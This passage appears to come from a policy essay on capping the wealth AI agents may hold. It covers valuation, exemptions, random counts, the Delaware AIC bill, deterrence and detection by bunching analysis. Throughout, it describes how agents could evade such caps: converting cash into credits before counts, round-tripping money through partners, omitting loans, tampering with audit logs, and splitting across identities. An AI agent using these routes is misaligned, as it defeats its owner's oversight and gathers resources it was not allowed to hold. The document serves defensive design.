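Favours stay outside this total, and the owner handles them by making the agent charge outsiders for its work.

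### Definition and valuation

The draft uses a general definition because, under a closed list, every new kind of asset would count as zero. But payment software can't apply a general definition alone, so the owner can attach a list of common holdings and their values. The software can then use the list for routine purchases and refer anything else to the owner.

Taking the higher of cost and value in use makes up for the gaps in each, but the owner then has to estimate value in use. To limit the work, the owner could do this only for holdings above $1,000 whose market price has risen by at least a quarter.

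Some drafters will prefer to count unsaleable credits at a discount, because the agent can't pay a person with them. If credits count at a fraction f of their face value, an agent that converts all its wealth into credits can hold up to C/f under a cap of C. A modest discount therefore raises the maximum by a limited amount. With a $10,000 cap, the maximum is about $14,300 if credits count at 70%, and $20,000 if they count at half. Leaving credits out of the count removes the limit on them.

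### An exemption for working stock

An agent needs supplies to do its job. The agent whose portfolio cost $18,500 uses $2,000 of API credits a month, so the draft exempts that amount.

| Holding | Cost | Value in use | Exempt | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| API credits | $3,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Reserved GPU time | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
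| Equipment | $1,500 | $1,500 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Loan to another agent | $2,000 | $1,800 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Total | $18,500 | $18,300 | $2,000 | $16,500 |

The agent has to shed $6,500. The simplest way is to send that much cash to its owner, which leaves it with $3,500 in cash and a counted total of exactly $10,000. Selling its other holdings would help much less. If it sold the equipment for $900, its total would fall by only $600, because the $900 would count as cash. Selling the equipment, the GPU time and the loan together would lower the total by $1,200.

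A tight exemption like this one blocks some sensible purchases. Suppose the provider offers $12,000 of credit, six months' supply, for $9,600. After the $2,000 exemption, the other $10,000 would use up the agent's whole limit, leaving no room for cash, equipment or anything else. The agent has to turn the offer down and pay $2,400 more over the six months. The owner can avoid this loss by buying the credit itself and releasing $2,000 to the agent each month, if the provider allows such restrictions. The unreleased credit doesn't count because the agent can't direct its use.

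A loose exemption brings the original gap back. If the limit exempted "credits the agent needs for its work" and let the agent decide what it needs, the agent could spend the $6,500 on more credits instead of sending it to the owner. Its counted total would fall to $9,000, while the cost of everything it has would stay at $18,500. It could then accept another $1,000 of income, turn that into credits too, and repeat this for as long as customers paid.

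Tying the exemption to past use is better, but it rewards waste. If the exemption equals last month's use, an agent that spends an extra $3,000 of credits on pointless jobs gets an extra $3,000 of exemption the next month. Averaging over three months gives the agent the same total, as an extra $1,000 a month for three months. A fixed sum removes the incentive, though the owner has to review it as the business grows.

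### When to count

Software can check wallet balances and most credit accounts continuously, so an agent can't hold $50,000 unnoticed between two monthly counts. A person usually has to check equipment, stock and informal loans, so it is more practical to count these on particular dates. The dates should be unpredictable, because banks have shrunk their balance sheets for known reporting dates. If an agent exceeds its limit on three days out of 30, a check on one random day a month has a 10% chance of catching it. Over a year, monthly checks have about a 72% chance of catching it at least once.

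The limit could instead apply to the average of the agent's daily balances, which would spare an honest agent that has one very good week. But an agent could then hold $25,000 for ten days and $2,500 for the other twenty and still average $10,000. Since an agent can misuse $25,000 in an afternoon, a limit on the average should come with a separate cap on the peak balance.

The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill on companies run by AI agents, takes a similar approach to minimum capital. Such a company must have enough capital "as of any date of determination", so it has no fixed date to prepare for. The owner's protection from liability for an act also depends on the company's capital at the time of that act.

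### Wealth that the definition misses

The look-back rule is mainly for gifts and underpriced sales, which leave no claim to count. Under a $10,000 cap and a 90-day look-back, an agent that has $10,000 and gives $8,000 to an unrelated agent still counts as having $10,000 for the next 90 days, so it can't take in more. SSI's penalty for giving money away can last up to 36 months, but an agent may need a shorter look-back to keep a business running. With a look-back of T days, an agent can move at most one full cap out of the count every T days. For a $10,000 cap, that is about $40,000 a year at 90 days and $10,000 a year at 365 days.

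A longer period is harder on honest agents. One that loses $8,000 to a thief would have little room to earn it back, which is why the owner can accept that the money is gone. There appears to be no evidence on how long the period should be for an AI agent. A reasonable starting point is a period longer than any contract the agent normally signs, so that a partner can't hold the money until the next job.

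American limits on futures trading offer a model for the clause on equivalent arrangements. The CFTC applies its position limits to futures and to "economically equivalent" swaps, which are private contracts with the same material terms as a futures contract. Differences in contract size don't matter. Because a trader could escape this narrow test by changing one material term, the rules also cover any swap that a trader uses to wilfully evade the limits. A trader who uses a hedging exemption to wilfully evade the limits loses the exemption.

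A holding limit needs a broader equivalence test than this, because an agent could get computing power through many kinds of contract. Suppose an agent pays a partner $5,000 for "membership", and the partner then runs the agent's jobs for free all year. The agent has much the same thing as $5,000 of prepaid computing, even though it has no credit balance, so the limit should count it as such. This test depends on what the agent can do with the arrangement, so nobody has to prove a motive.

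US tax law adds a test of purpose. Under section 7701(o) of the Internal Revenue Code, a transaction has economic substance only if, apart from its federal income tax effects, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it. The economic-position test works well for round trips, because an agent that sends $8,000 to a partner the day before a count and gets it back the day after has changed almost nothing except its counted total.

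Purpose is harder to establish, especially for an AI agent. The Delaware bill would presume that an agent intended any consequence of its actions that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably foresee. In a holding limit, that presumption would cover an agent that buys $8,500 of credits the day before a customer pays it. But it would also cover an honest bulk buyer, because every such purchase foreseeably makes room under a cash cap. A drafter who borrows the presumption should let the owner rebut it with records of ordinary use and reserve it for cases that the definition and the equivalence clause don't cover.

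An agent also needs a way to ask its owner before it acts. If the software can't classify a contract, it can hold the payment until the owner decides. This delays unusual deals, but ordinary purchases on the owner's list go through at once.

### Who reports what the wallet cannot show

In the example portfolio, the wallet shows only the $10,000 of cash. The provider knows the credit balance and the reserved hours, the borrower knows what it owes, and someone can inspect the equipment. If the agent reports these figures itself, it has a reason to leave some out when it is near its cap.

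The Delaware bill would require the agent running a company to keep a signed record of every action it takes, and would let the owner read any of the company's records. A signature shows who wrote a record, but the record could still be incomplete. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's review of the proposal, notes recent reports of AI agents manipulating records and audit logs, and raises the question of how anyone can verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence.

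Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest logs that agents can add to but not alter, with each entry cryptographically linked to the one before. Such a log prevents an agent from changing the record of a loan, but the agent could still leave the loan out, so the owner also needs statements from the other parties. The owner can require these as a condition of doing business with the agent, though a borrower colluding with the agent could send a false one.

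Tomašev and colleagues also recommend hiding the details of monitoring systems so that agents can't game them. This advice applies only partly to a holding limit. An honest agent has to know the cap, the definition and the exemptions to comply, but it doesn't need to know the date of the next count or which patterns prompt a review.

### Adding a spending limit

A spending limit slows any conversion that the holding limit misses, but how much depends on how far the spending limit exceeds what the agent needs for its work. Suppose the agent may spend $100 a day and needs about $67 of that for credits. It can convert the other $33 a day, or about $1,000 a month, and would need eight and a half months to build up $8,500 that the holding limit doesn't count. If the owner doubles the spending limit to allow for busy periods, that falls to just over two months.

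The spending limit also reduces what a thief can take from the wallet in a day. But it doesn't restrict the use of credits the agent has already bought, because using them involves no payment. An agent with $20,000 of prepaid computing could use it all in a day under a spending limit of $100. Only a usage cap enforced by the provider would prevent that. A spending limit also doesn't cover anything the agent receives in kind.

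The two limits can also interfere with each other. An agent that expects a large bill next month can't save for it if the holding limit is low, and can't pay it early if the spending limit is low. The owner should compare both limits with the agent's largest ordinary bill before setting them.

### Minimum capital for companies run by AI

Some lawmakers want the opposite of a cap on what AI agents can hold. Under the Delaware proposal, an AI agent would run an artificial intelligence company, or AIC, that could own property and make contracts in its own name. A person or an ordinary company would be its sole owner. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue that a recognised legal form creates a defined entity that can be held responsible and made to pay damages. Nay runs Norm Ai, which is leading the project with the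 state, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

The Delaware House bill would require an AIC to be "adequately capitalized". It must be able to stay in business and pay its debts on time, and have enough capital for its business. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount, which the Secretary of State would set, and its cash and cash equivalents must at least equal that minimum. The owner must provide the initial capital and add more when necessary, and creditors can enforce this duty. The AIC may not pay its owner if doing so would leave it below these requirements. The bill sets no maximum on what an AIC may hold.

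A holding limit can conflict with a required minimum. Suppose the example agent ran an AIC and the cash minimum was $10,000. To get under its holding limit, it would have to send its owner $6,500 in cash, but the bill would forbid the payment because only $3,500 would remain. If the minimum was $3,500 or less, the cash test would allow the payment. The asset test could still conflict with the holding limit, because it requires more assets as debts grow, while the limit counts assets without subtracting debts.

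The bill doesn't count a bank balance as cash if it is pledged as collateral "or otherwise restricted". The obvious compromise, keeping the minimum reserve in a locked account that creditors can reach but the agent can't, might therefore fail the cash test. Unless the wording changes, an owner would probably have to set the holding limit well above the minimum and accept that the agent could misuse the reserve.

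A drafter also shouldn't copy the bill's definitions into a cap. A floor is safer when it undercounts wealth, because creditors then have more protection than the figures suggest, but a cap is safer when it overcounts. For example, the bill's definition of cash equivalents leaves out four-month government bills. That omission makes a floor more cautious, but it would let an agent get around a cap by moving money into those bills.

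Critics doubt that minimum capital is enough. Fasken reports questions about whether some lines of business should have a higher minimum, and about who would pay if an AIC did more damage than it could cover. Christopher Bruner, a law professor quoted in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, sees no overall regulatory plan for dealing with the consequences of such companies. Patibanda-Sanchez replies in the same article that the aim is to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability.

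The bill had not become law by the end of November 2026, when Fasken described it as awaiting the legislature's return in January 2027. To pass, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members elected to each house. AICs could operate only in a supervised trial, with each test generally lasting up to 24 months. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless lawmakers extended it. According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*, James Comer, who chairs the House committee, has demanded documents on the plan because he is concerned that it could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless actions.

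### Giving agents something to lose

Another argument against a low cap is that an agent with no assets has nothing to lose. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, soniafpearson explores this idea for agents that nobody can trace to a legally accountable person or company. The essay draws on what the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem, in which liability deters someone only up to the value of the assets a court can seize.

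Suppose an agent has $10,000, and a court would take all of it if the agent were caught stealing. With a 25% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $2,500, so a theft worth $3,000 would be profitable. An agent with $100,000 would face an expected penalty of $25,000, but it would also have ten times as much to misuse, which is the reason for a holding limit.

The threat works only if the agent lasts long enough to suffer the loss, cares about money, and keeps its assets where a court can reach them. An agent might fail any of these conditions. For example, it could act through several legal identities, so that a fine on one takes only part of its wealth. It might also rewrite its own instructions so that fines no longer influence it, although soniafpearson points out that an agent indifferent to money could find its other goals harder to achieve.

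Fines may also lead agents to treat bad behaviour as something they can pay for. The larger risk, according to the essay, is that the agents that want money most would end up with the most of it. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) argues that an agent with goals of its own would need money or computing power, so the threat of losing them could give it a reason to obey the law. But the right to own property could also help a rogue agent build up wealth and power. The article opposes broad bans on legal personhood for AI, like those enacted in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, but accepts that the overall effect of personhood on AI behaviour is unclear.

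Compensating victims is a stronger reason for an agent to hold capital than deterrence is, because victims can use the money whether or not the agent cared about losing it. But the agent doesn't need to control that money. Its owner or an insurer can provide it, much as drivers carry insurance instead of keeping enough cash for a serious crash. This works less well for the agents soniafpearson has in mind, which have no traceable owner, but those agents are also the least likely to have anyone enforcing a holding limit.

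Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent post a bond before taking on high-consequence tasks. It would deposit assets in escrow and forfeit them if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. This is a compromise that gives the agent something to lose but keeps it from spending the assets in the meantime. A holding limit could exempt the required bond but nothing above that amount, since the agent could otherwise use the escrow account for savings. When the bond is returned, it should count as cash, and anything over the limit should go to the owner.

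### Resource triggers in agent markets

The same paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes controls for whole markets of AI agents. One is a circuit breaker that slows or halts activity when a single group of agents monopolises resources to an unusual degree. Another would quarantine agents and impose strict resource quotas after a threshold such as "computational resource monopolisation" is reached. The paper's descriptions of these triggers don't specify which resources count, so a market operator would face the same problem as someone drafting a holding limit.

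Suppose a market has 6,000 GPUs and one group of agents is running 300 of them, or 5%. If the group has also reserved 3,600 GPUs for next month, it holds 60% of next month's capacity. A trigger that measures only running GPUs wouldn't fire until that month began, when other agents would already be short of capacity.

A monopoly trigger also requires counting all of a group's accounts together, or the group could spread its reservations over many accounts. Unlike a holding limit in dollars, it also requires a figure for the market's total capacity. The paper separately lists a tax on excessive or dangerous accumulation of computing power. If the tax covered only some forms of computing power, agents would have an incentive to convert their holdings into the untaxed forms.

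### Testing the limit in a simulated business

Nobody appears to have tested a holding limit like this one on AI agents, so the checks below are proposals. The safest place to start is a simulated business, where the evaluator can see everything the agent has.

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) describes a simulation that could serve as a base for testing a holding limit. An agent runs a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers, and its score is its cash at the end. It has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising and funding research. Only three models finished above $1 million in their best runs, and none matched a simple rule-based program. But the strongest agents wrote code to forecast billing dates and future cash under different scenarios. An agent would need to make such forecasts to convert its money just before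 a payment arrived.

An evaluator would have to add the limit, along with prepaid credits, reservations and loans. The score should also change, because rewarding cash at the end conflicts with a cap on cash. The evaluator could instead score the agent on how much money it sends its owner over the 500 days, so that it can score well while staying within the limit.

The evaluator could then run the same agent under several versions of the limit:

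- no limit at all
- a cap on cash only
- the full draft
- the full draft with a loose exemption for working stock

CEO-Bench is useful for such comparisons because separate random-number generators control different parts of the simulation. With the same seed, market research turns up the same customer groups in the same order whatever else the agent does, so luck accounts for less of the difference between runs. An evaluator would still need far more than the three runs per model that Chen and colleagues report, because even the strongest models didn't consistently make a profit.

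Customers in the simulation follow fixed rules, so an agent cannot win them over with unrealistic promises. Borrowers should follow fixed rules too if the aim is to measure formal loans. To find out whether agents store wealth as favours, the evaluator would need other agents that can negotiate, which would make the results less predictable.

A good way to measure whether the limit works is to divide the agent's usable wealth, meaning the value in use of everything it has, by the cap. The example portfolio is worth $18,300 in use, so under a $10,000 cap its ratio is 1.83. After the agent sends $6,500 to its owner, the ratio falls to 1.18. The exemption allows a ratio of up to about 1.2, so a much higher ratio would suggest a gap in the definition or the valuation. A low ratio is weak evidence that the limit works if the agent never earned enough to approach its cap.

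The evaluator should also record what the limit costs. If agents under the full draft send their owners 20% less money than agents with no limit, the drafter can remove clauses one at a time to look for the ones responsible. A rule that agents satisfy only by turning customers away is probably too strict.

### Warning signs in real accounts

Once an agent starts work, its owner can no longer see everything it has. An owner of many agents can still look for bunching, an unusual number of counted totals just below the cap.

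The economist David Seim used this method to study Sweden's former wealth tax, which took 1.5% of net wealth above a threshold. The analyst sorts taxpayers into narrow bands of reported wealth and counts the people in each. The analyst then fits a smooth curve to the bands further from the threshold to estimate how many people would have been near it without the tax. Any excess of people just below the threshold is a response to the tax. Seim found an excess and attributed it mainly to how people reported their wealth, not to lower saving.

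Suppose 1,000 agents have a $10,000 cap, and an estimated 20 of them would have between $9,500 and $10,000 without it. If 70 actually do, the excess is 50. With a hard cap, however, it is difficult to estimate how many would be in that range without the cap. Swedish taxpayers could report wealth above the threshold and pay the tax, but agents that obey a cap all stay below it, so they provide no data above it. The owner needs figures from before the cap, or from similar agents with a higher cap.

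Bunching also has innocent causes. If software sends any excess to the owner, every successful agent will hold exactly $10,000. It is more useful to compare agents whose holdings other parties report with agents that report their own. If only the second group bunches, false reporting is a likely explanation. An agent that converts so much that its counted total drops to $4,000 won't show up in this analysis.

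Credits that expire unused are another sign. An agent whose credits lapse may be paying to keep a reserve ready, or it may be bad at forecasting, as the models Lin and colleagues tested were. Buying the same surplus again after several expiries is more suspicious than buying it once. This sign would miss a careful evader, who would choose credits that don't expire.

If an agent never asks for a loan to be repaid, the loan may be a gift to an ally, or the borrower may be keeping the money until the agent wants it. The owner should therefore check whether the borrower belongs in the same group as the agent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching transaction records for circular payments among supposedly independent agents, which could reveal loans that go from A to B to C and back to A.

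Most alarms will probably be false if few agents evade the limit. Suppose 10 agents in 1,000 do, and a warning sign flags 80% of them along with 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 8 evaders and about 50 honest agents, so about one flagged agent in seven is an evader. A single sign should therefore lead to a review of the agent's purchases and supplier statements. During the review, the owner can block new reservations and loans but let the agent finish its current jobs.
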